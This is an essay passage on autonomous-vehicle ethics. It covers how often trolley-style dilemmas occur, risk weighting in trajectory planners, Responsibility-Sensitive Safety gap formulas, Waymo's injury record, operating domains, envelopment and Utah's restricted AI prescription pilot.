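Etzioni and Etzioni describe the cases that neither law nor an owner's preferences would cover as "once-in-a million-miles". They meant this as a figure of speech, but it is also useful as a rate. According to Goodall, a typical American driver crashes about once every 160,000 miles, or every 12 years. At that annual mileage, driving a million miles takes 75 years, so a once-in-a-million-miles event happens to a driver about once in a lifetime.

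Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). If morally fraught situations arose once per million miles, the cars would have encountered about 270 of them.

That rate is only illustrative, and it is far too high for choices between lives. Etzioni and Etzioni cite American figures for 2013 of 77 injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so one case per million miles would make these outliers more common than injuries. A choice between two deaths ends in at least one death, so such choices can't be more frequent than deaths. At the 2013 rate, 270 million miles of human driving would produce about three deaths. Presumably few if any of them would involve a choice of victim, so Waymo may well never have faced a true trolley case.

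Even a tiny rate of morally fraught situations would produce some cases worldwide. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year. If one trolley case occurred every 12 billion miles, there would be about 1,000 a year.

| Assumed rate of forced choices | In 270 million miles | In 12 trillion miles |
|---|---|---|
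| One per million miles (the figure of speech) | 270 | 12 million |
| One per 92 million miles (the US death rate in 2013) | 3 | 130,000 |
| One per 12 billion miles (the blog's example) | 0.02 | 1,000 |

None of the rows is a measurement, but the table shows that whether cases are "rare" depends on what they are compared with. A thousand cases a year would be a tiny share of all road deaths, and a society might reasonably decide to tolerate them. But that decision would affect a thousand people, and a manufacturer whose software drove most of those miles would know in advance that some of the cases would occur.

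### Moral choices in ordinary driving

The premise that morally fraught situations are rare and easy to recognise looks fairly plausible if they are only crashes in which the vehicle must choose whom to hit, but much less plausible if they include ordinary driving.

Himmelreich gives two reasons why what he calls mundane situations are harder for a machine's designers than for a human driver. These situations include approaching a crossing with a poor view of the pavement, turning across oncoming traffic, and getting through a busy junction. First, a person told to "slow down" knows roughly what to do, but software needs a more exact instruction, which depends on the visibility, the car behind and the chance that somebody will step out. Second, a company that programs its cars to brake late sets a policy for every crossing they use, while one driver's habit of braking late affects few people.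 Copying human drivers would not solve the problem, because in research Himmelreich cites, their willingness to give way varied with the pedestrian's age and race.

These decisions are easy to overlook. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, describes a driver who swerves a little to avoid a jaywalker. She takes a small risk to protect someone she owes no legal duty, and probably wouldn't remember it as an ethical decision. The abstract of a study of everyday traffic decisions by Michael Pflanzer and colleagues, reproduced in Shipman (2025), describes such low-stakes situations as underexplored compared with trolley cases. This is a problem for the second half of premise 1, because people who can recognise an imagined trolley case may not notice that they are making a moral choice when they set a following distance.

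Goodall proposes treating all these decisions as *risk management*, where the risk of an event is its magnitude (how bad it would be) multiplied by its probability. A car might estimate a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that the next lane is clear. It can then compare the risks of changing lanes and of staying in its lane. Unlike a list of forbidden actions, this method always produces a recommendation, so it avoids Scheutz's problem of the robot whose options are all forbidden.

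One of Goodall's examples is a Google patent from 2015. A driverless car has stopped behind a large lorry and can't see the traffic light. Moving left would give it a better view but carries some danger. The patent lists a magnitude and a probability for each thing that could go wrong:

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
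| An oncoming vehicle hitting the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hitting the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The lorry hitting the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Losing the camera's current view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Interfering with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

Goodall stresses that the magnitudes are only examples and that Google may never have used such a system. With these numbers, a small chance of hitting a pedestrian counts exactly as much as a larger chance of losing a camera view, and the inconvenience of a missed turn outweighs all four collision risks combined. Someone has to choose the magnitudes, and that person decides how much danger to other people a car may create for the sake of a turn, even in a situation like the one behind the lorry, where no one is about to die.

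Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) describe a *statistical trolley* in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. A single trip hardly ever presents a choice between victims, but when cars repeat the same manoeuvre millions of times, some crashes become practically certain, and a small change in how the cars drive can move those crashes from one group of people to another. Bonnefon and colleagues write that everyone agrees autonomous cars ought to save lives. That agreement doesn't determine whose lives the cars should save. Hölzer warns that a system which reduces the total number of crashes may still shift danger from people inside vehicles to people outside them.

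### A lane between a lorry and a cyclist

A car's position within its lane is a convenient example, because traffic law mostly leaves it to the driver. According to Goodall, most lanes are nearly twice as wide as a typical vehicle. Another Google patent, from 2014, describes an automated car that, when between a large truck and a small car, moves slightly towards the small car because hitting it would do less damage. Many human drivers probably do the same. When a whole fleet does it, drivers of small cars have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, and Goodall objects that this transfers risk "without anyone's consent".

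Suppose instead that the car is passing between a lorry and a cyclist. It can stay in the centre of its lane or move 30 centimetres towards the lorry. The numbers below are invented. Harm is scored from 0 to 100, where 100 is death, and expected harm is the number of collisions per million passes multiplied by the harm each one does.

| | Centre of the lane | Nearer the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the cyclist, per million passes | 4 | 1 |
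| Expected harm to the cyclist (50 per collision) | 200 | 50 |
| Collisions with the lorry, per million passes | 2 | 6 |
| Expected harm to the car's passenger (30 per collision) | 60 | 180 |
| Expected harm to the lorry driver (1 per collision) | 2 | 6 |
| **Total collisions** | **6** | **7** |
| **Total expected harm** | **262** | **236** |

Staying in the centre causes fewer collisions and is safer for the passenger. Moving nearer the lorry does less harm overall and is much safer for the cyclist, but it triples the passenger's risk. If a fleet makes this manoeuvre ten million times a year, moving nearer the lorry prevents 30 collisions with cyclists and causes 40 more with lorries. Two careful engineers will therefore program the car differently if one aims for the fewest crashes and the other for the least harm.

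Reducing total harm would not always favour the cyclist either. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* gives the example of an autonomous car with a lone cyclist on one side and a car carrying four people on the other. Driving closer to the cyclist reduces the risk of hitting the other car.

People may disagree less than expected about where a driverless car should drive within its lane. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked nearly 11,000 people in eight countries to choose the car's position and found strikingly similar preferences across the countries. If that finding holds up, lane position is less fraught than a trolley case, and lawmakers could more easily write a rule that most people accept. But people within each country may disagree even when the national averages are similar, and the passenger and the cyclist still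 have opposite interests in where the car drives.

### What the calculation should count

The table assumes that harm is what matters, but Keeling uses trolley cases to argue that this is too simple. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car could save the crowd by accelerating into him and deflecting the motorcycle, but this would kill him. If only the amount of harm counted, the car would have to hit him. Most people would think the car is allowed to brake instead, so it seems to matter whether the car does the harm or merely allows it.

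According to Keeling, such cases are useful even if no car ever meets one. There are no ideal gases either, but the ideal gas law still tells engineers a good deal about real ones, because it isolates how pressure, volume and temperature depend on each other. A trolley case likewise isolates one moral consideration at a time. Real driving adds uncertainty, which a standard decision rule handles by choosing the action with the highest expected utility:

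EU(a) = Σ cr(ω) × u(a, ω)

Here ω is a way the world might be (for example, one in which the pedestrian steps out), cr(ω) is the probability the car assigns to it, and u(a, ω) is the moral value of what happens if the car does a in that world. Sensors and statistics help estimate cr, but they can't provide u. Keeling argues that talk of expected utility is meaningless until somebody has settled what utility is.

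Keeling aims the argument partly at De Freitas and others, who wrote that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. This is slightly unfair to them, since a main safety goal needn't be the only thing that matters morally, but the general point holds. Goodall describes a case in which the opposite mistake is tempting. A car that treats every life alike would leave more room for a motorcyclist without a helmet than for one wearing a helmet, because the first is more likely to die in a crash. Many people would think that unfair to the careful rider, and an engineer who has considered the case may decide that the car should ignore helmets.

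None of this requires the car to think about trolley cases. Keeling's argument is addressed to the people who choose u.

### A planner with ethics in its cost function

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) built this kind of weighing into a *trajectory planner*, the part of the software that chooses a car's next path. They described it as the first such planner in line with the recommendations of the European Commission's expert group, and published the code.

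The planner generates many possible paths. For each path and each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the estimated harm. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where each road user will go. The harm estimate depends on speeds, masses, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle, with coefficients fitted to American crash data. It excludes age and gender by design. The planner then rejects any path that exceeds a *maximum acceptable risk*, unless no better path exists. For example, it won't overtake a group of cyclists at high risk if it can stay behind them. The limit can't be zero, because the car would then never move.

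Among the remaining paths, the planner picks the one with the lowest cost, which combines comfort, progress towards the destination and risk. The risk part is

J_risk = w_B (J_B − J_R) + w_E J_E + w_M J_M

where each w is a weight that somebody has to choose, and:

- J_B is the average risk to everyone nearby
- J_R is a discount for people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule
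- J_E is the average difference in risk between one person and another
- J_M is based on the worst injury that anyone could suffer, however unlikely.

With the invented numbers from the lane example, moving towards the lorry lowers the average risk from 87 to 79 and the average difference from 132 to 116, and leaves the worst possible injury unchanged, so the planner would move over. But suppose the cyclist has broken a traffic rule and the planner halves the weight of her risk. The total risk is then 162 in the centre and 211 nearer the lorry, so the centre now has the lower average risk. A discount that somebody chose has moved the car 30 centimetres towards her. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the size of that discount to future research and insist only that it never reach 100%, since the planner would then ignore any harm to her.

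If every path is too risky, the planner drops comfort and progress from the calculation and compares risks alone. It handles a trolley case with the same formula it uses for overtaking. The expert group had similarly treated dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management. On this approach, no clear boundary separates ordinary driving from moral decisions, so it is hard to see how anyone could count the moral decisions and find them rare.

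Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 traffic scenarios and argue that a selfish planner, which protects its own passengers first, puts weaker road users at greater risk. Since then, engineers have also worked on *end-to-end* driving, in which one trained model replaces separate programs for perception and planning. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* describes such models as trained mainly to copy human behaviour. It proposes training them towards a functional version of phronesis, the ancient Greek term for practical wisdom, so that they drive as a virtuous driver would in everyday traffic.

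### Choices made before the car sets off

Defenders of law and custom can reply that Goodall's magnitudes and Geisslinger's weights are human decisions. Engineers choose them before the car leaves the factory, regulators can inspect them, and the car just does the arithmetic. Goodall writes that engineers must decide "ahead of time" how sure a car has to be that the way is clear before it crosses a double yellow line, and whether it can be less sure when avoiding a fallen pedestrian than when avoiding a plastic bag. Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles with nobody inside, has announced that its vehicles can put people's safety ahead of their cargo in an unavoidable collision. That priority is also a company's decision, and the vehicle doesn't need to reflect on it.

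I think the reply mostly works against the claim that cars need moral judgement of their own, but it does so by giving up premise 1. If engineers have to settle lane positions, following distances and braking at crossings in advance, then morally loaded decisions arise on practically every trip. The argument for law and custom can still hold, but it then requires constraints that can settle a very large number of small conflicts, not just the few dramatic ones it had seemed to involve.

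The reply also leaves open who makes these decisions. Etzioni and Etzioni want the law to set limits and each owner's preferences to determine the rest, such as how much extra room to give pedestrians, but manufacturers currently make many of the decisions. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that other design choices matter far more morally than trolley cases, and it devotes a section to the value functions in the vehicles' software. Manufacturers can get such choices wrong even when they mean well. In one of Goodall's examples, engineers set the gap that a car leaves around pedestrians according to how much injured people in each district have received in settlements. If people in poor districts settle for less, the cars pass closer to them. This puts poor people at greater risk without anyone having decided that it should, and a legislature that didn't know about the setting could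 hardly have forbidden it.

Regulators could take over some of these decisions. Geisslinger and colleagues note that speed limits and rules on safe distances already imply a view about how much risk is acceptable, and a regulator could set a maximum explicitly. This is harder with end-to-end driving, because there may be no weight for the cyclist that anyone can read or change. The distance the car keeps from her results from the engineers' choice of training data, but they may never have considered that distance. A regulator could still measure it by running the car past cyclists many times. De Freitas and colleagues propose tests of this general kind, which would check a car's common sense as part of testing whether it follows the rules of the road. But to pass or fail a car on such a test, the regulator would first have to decide how much room a cyclist should get when there is a lorry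 on the other side.

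## Preventing dilemmas through safe design and driving rules

Regulators would have fewer such conflicts to settle if engineers and road planners could prevent them. The idea that people have a duty to prevent them comes from a debate in moral philosophy that was not about machines.

### Marcus's duty to avoid conflicts

Kant, Mill and many later philosophers assumed that an adequate moral theory never requires a person to do two things when they can do only one. Ruth Barcan Marcus disagreed in her 1980 article "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* explains, Marcus calls a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. Defence lawyers, for example, must keep their clients' secrets and must also be candid with the court. When a client lies under oath, the circumstances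 make these duties clash, but the rules are still consistent because they would not clash in a world where clients never lied.

The same is true of Scheutz's car. The rules "don't hit a pedestrian" and "don't ram an occupied car" conflict when the boy runs out, but a car that could always stop in time would never have to break either.

Marcus accepts that moral dilemmas can be real. Greenspan (1983) illustrates Marcus's view with a doctor whose two patients need him equally. He ought to save each of them but can't save both. Because such conflicts come from circumstances, and people control some of their circumstances, Marcus thinks people have a second-order duty (a duty about their other duties) to arrange their lives and institutions so that, as far as possible, they can do everything they ought to do. For instance, a hospital could hire a second doctor.

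Some engineering courses teach this idea. PDH Academy's *Engineering Ethics* (2014), a training course, describes a higher-order obligation to make it possible to do what ought to be done. 4TU's *Engineering Ethics*, a set of lecture slides, applies Marcus's principle to technologies such as smart electricity meters, where a better design might provide both the security and the privacy that people want. In Scheutz's terms, better brakes add an action to a set of permissible actions that would otherwise be empty.

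An easy way to comply with Marcus's duty is to have very few other duties. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, imagines a moral code that requires people only to stay silent and celibate. No one's duties under this code would conflict with anyone else's, but he thinks it sacrifices too much for simplicity. A driverless car that never goes on the road avoids dilemmas in much the same way.

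The principle also does not help someone who is already in a dilemma. The doctor with two dying patients learns only that the hospital should have planned better, and a car's software must produce some steering command however well anyone planned.

### Dilemmas that other people cause

An older view treats a dilemma as the result of an earlier wrong. McConnell quotes the philosopher Alan Donagan on a distinction drawn by Thomas Aquinas. A moral system allows *perplexity simpliciter* if someone who has obeyed every rule can still find that he must break one rule to obey another. It allows *perplexity secundum quid* if someone can face such a conflict because he has already broken a rule, for example by making two promises he knows he can't both keep. Aquinas thought that a sound moral system could allow only the second kind.

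Some driving dilemmas result from an earlier mistake. If a car drives too fast past a row of parked cars and then can't stop for a child, the mistake was the speed, and whoever chose that speed is to blame. But a car can also face a dilemma without having broken any rule, as when a bus swerves into its lane on a narrow bridge.

A dilemma can arise without any wrongdoing. In one of McConnell's examples, two parents who don't know about each other each promise a daughter the same kind of doll for her birthday, and the only shop in town that sells it has one left. Neither has done anything wrong, but they can't both keep their promises. On the road, a driver who has an unforeseeable heart attack may force a dilemma on everyone nearby. McConnell adds that people need to know what to do next even when wrongdoing did cause the conflict. The same applies to a car that faces a dilemma because it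 was speeding.

Sometimes one person's wrongdoing leaves someone else facing a dilemma. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) points out that, before the pandemic, governments had often made dilemmas more likely, for example by cutting health budgets. A doctor with too few ventilators would then have to choose between patients because of someone else's decision years earlier.

Marcus's principle handles these cases better than Aquinas's distinction because it concerns preventing future dilemmas and applies to institutions as well as individuals. It applies no matter whose fault the swerving bus is. If vehicles predictably cross the centre line on a certain bridge, the road authority can put up a barrier, and engineers can program their cars to slow down before the bridge. But the principle covers only dangers that somebody can foresee and influence, and following it would reduce the number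 of dilemmas without eliminating them.

### The German Ethics Commission's Rule 5

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a 14-member commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up 20 ethical rules. Rule 5 turns something very like Marcus's principle into policy by requiring designers to build the technology so that "critical situations do not arise in the first place", and it explicitly counts dilemmas among them.

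Rule 5 also lists ways to do this:

- limiting the cars to controllable traffic environments (a form of restriction)
- improving their sensors and brakes
- giving signals to people who are at risk
- building "intelligent" roads that help to prevent hazards.

The cars should drive defensively, anticipate trouble and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

The Commission did not expect prevention to work every time. Rule 5 applies wherever prevention is "practically possible", and the Commission concedes in its introduction that accidents will continue while automated cars share the road with other traffic. Under Rule 2, the authorities may license automated driving only if it can be expected to cause less harm than human driving. Under Rule 3, technically unavoidable risks do not rule it out if the overall balance is positive. Rules 7 to 9 cover cases where prevention fails.

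To program a car to drive defensively, an engineer needs to know how many metres to leave and how hard to brake.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to supply those numbers is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents it as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care.

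They start by giving up on absolute safety. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other cars, can't guarantee that none of them will hit it, and it could avoid that position only by staying in the parking lot. Their goal is a car that never causes an accident and can make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. They also want the rules to be useful, meaning that a car following them doesn't drive so timidly that it blocks traffic, and to be able to prove that the car follows them.

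RSS formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give you, not something you take. (A car with a green light must still brake for one that is stuck in the junction.)
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

For the first rule, the car behind needs a gap that is big enough in the worst case that it is reasonable to plan for. In that case the car in front suddenly brakes hard, while the car behind takes a moment to react, is accelerating during that moment, and then brakes less hard than the car in front. The minimum safe gap is

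d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)}

where:

- v_r is the speed of the rear car
- v_f is the speed of the front car
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the rear car's response time
- a is the most that the rear car will accelerate during the response time
- b_min is the least that the rear car will brake after the response time
- b_max is the most that the front car will brake.

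The part before the minus sign is the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the part after it is the distance the front car takes to stop. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h, or about 45 mph). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at the minimum rate of 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at the maximum rate of 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres, plus 0.4 metres from accelerating, and reaches 21.5 m/s. Braking from that speed takes another 57.8 metres. The front car stops in 400/16 = 25 metres. The rear car therefore needs a gap of 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres, or a little over two seconds at 20 m/s.

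### Why nobody collides if everybody complies

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d_min, and the rear car must then make a *proper response*. It may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must stay where it is.

The proof that this prevents collisions works by induction, which means showing that if the cars are safe at one stage they will also be safe at the next:

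1. The cars start with a safe gap.
2. Before they can collide, the gap has to become unsafe, so there is a first moment at which it does.
3. At that moment the gap is only just too small, and the rear car begins its proper response.
4. The formula makes the gap large enough for exactly this response to the hardest braking it allows for. So the cars either return to a safe gap or stop without touching.
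5. The argument then starts again from step 1.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a safe sideways distance in the same way. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If every car on a multi-lane road always responds properly, no cars collide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also extend the definitions to junctions, car parks and pedestrians. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), by other researchers, reports a computer-checked proof, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that RSS prevents collisions between cars travelling one behind the other.

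This result makes RSS consistent in Marcus's sense, because there is a possible world in which everyone can obey all the rules all the time. But consistency depends on which duties the rules leave out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that they could have required a car to speed up slightly when another car approaches fast from behind. If the car in front then braked, the car in the middle would have to speed up and slow down at the same time. RSS avoids that conflict by not imposing the duty, which is a mild version of McConnell's silent and celibate society.

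In the case of the boy and the ball, RSS applies well before the boy appears. Pedestrians have priority on a residential street, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a child hidden behind a parked car as an example of limited visibility, so the car should already be driving cautiously. If it is still too close to stop, RSS requires an evasive manoeuvre only if the car can make one without breaching its duties to anyone else. The car therefore wouldn't ram the occupied car, but would brake and hit the boy. Here RSS settles the dilemma in advance rather than preventing it. D'Amato and colleagues also note that RSS doesn't specifically address cases where a car could prevent harm only by breaking the traffic code.

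### Collisions that the rules can't prevent

The guarantee of no collisions holds only if everybody follows the rules, and human drivers don't. *Vision Zero* (2019) proposes a partial remedy, a version of RSS for driver-assistance systems that would brake automatically when a human driver gets too close. It would not cover cyclists, pedestrians or older cars.

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates how often a human driver would be unable to avoid a crash when another vehicle does something awkward. The estimates come from simulations of each type of event:

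| Event | Estimated chance that a human driver can't avoid a collision |
|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes | 1 in 1,300 |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 1 in 490 |
| The driver comes up behind a slower vehicle | 1 in 390,000 |

Whether a driver can avoid a crash depends heavily on speed. At 50 m/s (180 km/h), even a skilled and attentive driver would probably crash in a wide range of cut-ins.

RSS is also a guarantee about blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bill, who is driving safely and has the right of way when seven-year-old Johnny skids under his car on a sledge and dies. Bill did nothing wrong and couldn't have seen Johnny coming, so his driving could satisfy a promise never to cause an accident even though a child died. The German Commission's Rule 5 goes further than RSS by requiring designers to minimise the danger to vulnerable people, whether or not those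 people are at fault.

The proof also assumes that the car locates everyone correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensor errors separately, by proposing that at least two independent systems be able to detect any object, so that a crash requires both to fail. This makes errors rarer, but a car that misclassifies a child as a shadow can still hit her while following RSS perfectly.

Even with perfect sensors, a car can get into a position from which it has no way out. The roboticists Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama introduced the term *inevitable collision state* for this. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) adapts their definition to aircraft:

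X_ICS = {x : for every path η in Γ(x, ∞), there is an s ≥ 0 such that η(s) is in X⁻}

Here x is the vehicle's state, such as its position and heading. Γ(x, ∞) is the set of all paths, however long, that the vehicle could physically follow from x. η is one of those paths, η(s) is the point at distance s along it, and X⁻ is the set of forbidden states, such as being inside a mountain. So x is an inevitable collision state if every path from it eventually hits something. A small plane in a valley that is too narrow to turn in and too steep to climb out of may be in such a state several minutes before it crashes.

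This definition shows why prevention has to begin early. To avoid a collision, a vehicle must avoid every state from which one is certain. The definition also describes a trolley case more exactly, as an inevitable collision state in which different paths hit different people. For cars, the obstacles move, so whether a collision is inevitable can depend on what other people do next.

*ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of AI driving models, gives some idea of how much warning a car needs to avoid a collision by braking. Its designers inserted hazards into the car's path at various distances. When the hazard was half a second ahead, braking at up to 8 m/s² could not have prevented the collision in 22% of cases in one set of scenes and 28% in another. With longer warnings, braking could always have prevented the collision. These figures cover only braking along the car's original path. Swerving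 might have prevented some of the remaining collisions, but somebody would then have to decide what the car may swerve into.

### The price of a wider gap

Engineers can reduce most of these dangers by making the car more cautious, but this has drawbacks. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the 43.2-metre gap. The last column assumes that every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

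| Assumption | Safe gap at 20 m/s | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 43.2 m | 1,500 |
| The front car might stop instantly | 68.2 m | 1,000 |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 62.6 m | 1,100 |
| The rear car will brake by at least 6 m/s² | 23.9 m | 2,500 |
| The rear car will brake by at least 8 m/s² | 14.3 m | 3,700 |

If cars kept enough distance to allow for the car ahead stopping instantly, the road's capacity would fall by a third. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject planning for instant stops because it would prevent normal traffic flow. But cars do occasionally stop almost instantly, for example when they hit something, and a driver who assumed they wouldn't may then run into one. Better brakes and faster responses are a more attractive way to gain safety, since they shorten the distance needed between cars without making anyone less safe.

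Driving past parked cars involves a similar trade-off. Suppose a car holds its speed for half a second before responding, then brakes at 8 m/s². It needs 13.4 metres to stop from 25 mph, 7.4 metres from 17 mph (the speed of the Waymo car in Santa Monica) and 3.5 metres from 10 mph. If a child could step out four metres ahead, the car can reliably avoid a collision only at 10 mph. At that speed, driving down a 200-metre street takes 45 seconds, compared with 18 seconds at 25 mph. Most people would accept that delay outside a school at half past three, but perhaps not on every street with parked cars at every hour.

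So someone has to decide how much delay a given reduction in danger is worth, which is the same kind of moral question as how to share risk between a cyclist and a passenger. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values in the formula, because these determine what each driver may assume about the others. The values could differ for human drivers and computers, and for dry roads and ice. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) observes that the boundary in RSS between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. D'Amato and colleagues argue that lawmakers and courts have refined traffic law until it reflects the balance between safety and mobility that society demands.

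This is a reasonable argument for letting public bodies choose the numbers, but it doesn't settle which numbers they should choose. A regulator who writes 8 m/s² into a standard makes one choice for everyone, whereas human drivers have each made their own. Mobileye's engineers have thought harder about these values than most regulators have, but the company has a commercial interest in a standard that lets its cars drive briskly.

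### Waymo's injury record

Waymo's record is the best evidence of how well prevention works on real roads. Fortune reported that the company found its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles.

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo described the method in a peer-reviewed article in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles. They counted crashes in which anyone reported an injury, regardless of fault, and compared the rate per mile with that of human drivers in the same areas and on similar roads. They took the human rate from police records and raised it to allow for unreported injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer with other vehicles at junctions. Crashes at junctions are often partly another driver's mistake, so the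 junction result suggests that a cautious car can make up for many such mistakes.

The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, tired and distracted ones, so the figures don't show that Waymo's cars are 82% safer than a careful, sober driver. This hardly matters for Rule 2 of the German Commission, which only requires less harm than human driving causes. Rule 5 is stricter because it requires companies to do everything practical to keep their cars out of critical situations, and a company could fail to do that even if its cars were much safer than the average driver.

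The record provides less evidence about deaths, because there have been so few. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated that demonstrating a death rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers would take about 30 billion miles, more than a hundred times as far as Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. They add that the count would have to start again after every change to the planning software. They therefore argue for proofs instead of mileage, though a proof is only as reliable as its assumptions about other drivers and sensors.

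Injury counts also do not measure how often dilemmas occur. A robotaxi that a lorry hits from behind at a red light adds to the count even though it had no moral choice to make, while a car that swerves around a child and narrowly misses a cyclist may have faced a serious dilemma but adds nothing. Dilemmas have probably become rarer along with crashes, since both tend to begin with a car going too fast or detecting a hazard too late. But other road users are likely to have caused a larger share of the crashes that remain, and careful driving does least to prevent those.

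## Restricting where and for what a system may be used

A regulator can keep driverless cars off the kinds of road where careful driving is not enough. This requires an exact description of where the cars may go, which engineers already write.

### The operating domain as a permit condition

That description is the car's operating domain. All its conditions must hold at once, so a stationary car can leave its domain when, for example, fog settles on the street. Most regulators use the terms of SAE International, an engineering society, to classify automated cars. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, which means they need no human ready to take over but drive only inside their domain. A Level 5 car, which nobody sells, would drive wherever a competent person could.

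Under the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in 2018, a manufacturer had to describe the domain in its permit application and certify that its cars could not drive themselves outside it. The legal limit therefore had to be built into the cars. The DMV can approve a domain, attach conditions to it or remove part of it without knowing how the software chooses between braking and swerving. This is a large advantage when the software is a trained model that nobody can easily inspect.

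### Envelopment

A restriction of this kind leaves the world unchanged and keeps the machine out of the difficult parts. Engineers can also change the surroundings until a simple machine can cope with them, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls *envelopment*. He took the word from industrial robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space in which it can work. His standard example is the dishwasher. Engineers built a box in which spraying hot water is enough to clean the plates, rather than a robot that scrubs them at a sink as a person does.

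Scott Robbins, who with van Wynsberghe favoured limiting how machines are used rather than building moral machines, applies the idea to AI in *AI and the Path to Envelopment* (2020). He argues that people can safely use a system whose reasoning they don't understand if they keep it in a suitable envelope. To build one, they need to know the system's training data, inputs, function and possible outputs, and the boundaries within which it works.

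Driverless metros are among the best examples. A train can't swerve, so its hardest decision is whether to brake sharply for someone near the platform edge when braking may throw standing passengers to the floor. Many driverless lines, such as line 14 in Paris, have *platform screen doors*, glass barriers along the platform edge with doors that open only when a train has stopped, so trains seldom have to brake for anyone. Vancouver's driverless trains run without such barriers and rely instead on sensors that detect people on the track.

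Most deaths on metro tracks are suicides, and three studies have measured how platform barriers affect them. Law and colleagues (2009) found that suicides fell by about 60% in Hong Kong, with no sign that they had moved to platforms without doors. Chung and colleagues (2016) found an 89% reduction in Seoul. In Tokyo, where the barriers were only half-height, Ueda and colleagues (2015) estimated a 76% reduction, though with so few cases the true figure could have been anywhere from 33% to 93%. The trains mostly had drivers, so these studies measure the effect of the doors rather than the safety of driverless trains. They are still relevant to envelopment because the doors work the same way with or without a driver.

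Passengers and taxpayers pay for platform doors. New York's transit authority concluded that it could install them at only 128 of its 472 subway stations, at a cost of about $7 billion. The doors also create a new place to get trapped. In January 2022, an elderly passenger died after getting caught at the doors on Shanghai's driverless line 15.

Doing the same for cars would mean fencing off pavements, or forbidding people to cross except at gates. That might well have saved the boy with the ball, but children would lose a street to play in and pedestrians would have to walk further. Floridi himself warns that people may end up adapting their lives to their machines.

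### Utah's acne prescriptions

A system can also be restricted to a list of permitted actions. In October 2026 Utah let a company called Nolla Health use an AI system to issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

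Utah uses a contract to suspend some of its licensing rules for one product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months and covers the AI "solely as outlined" in Nolla's proposal. The company may not disclaim liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause or advertise the arrangement as a state endorsement.

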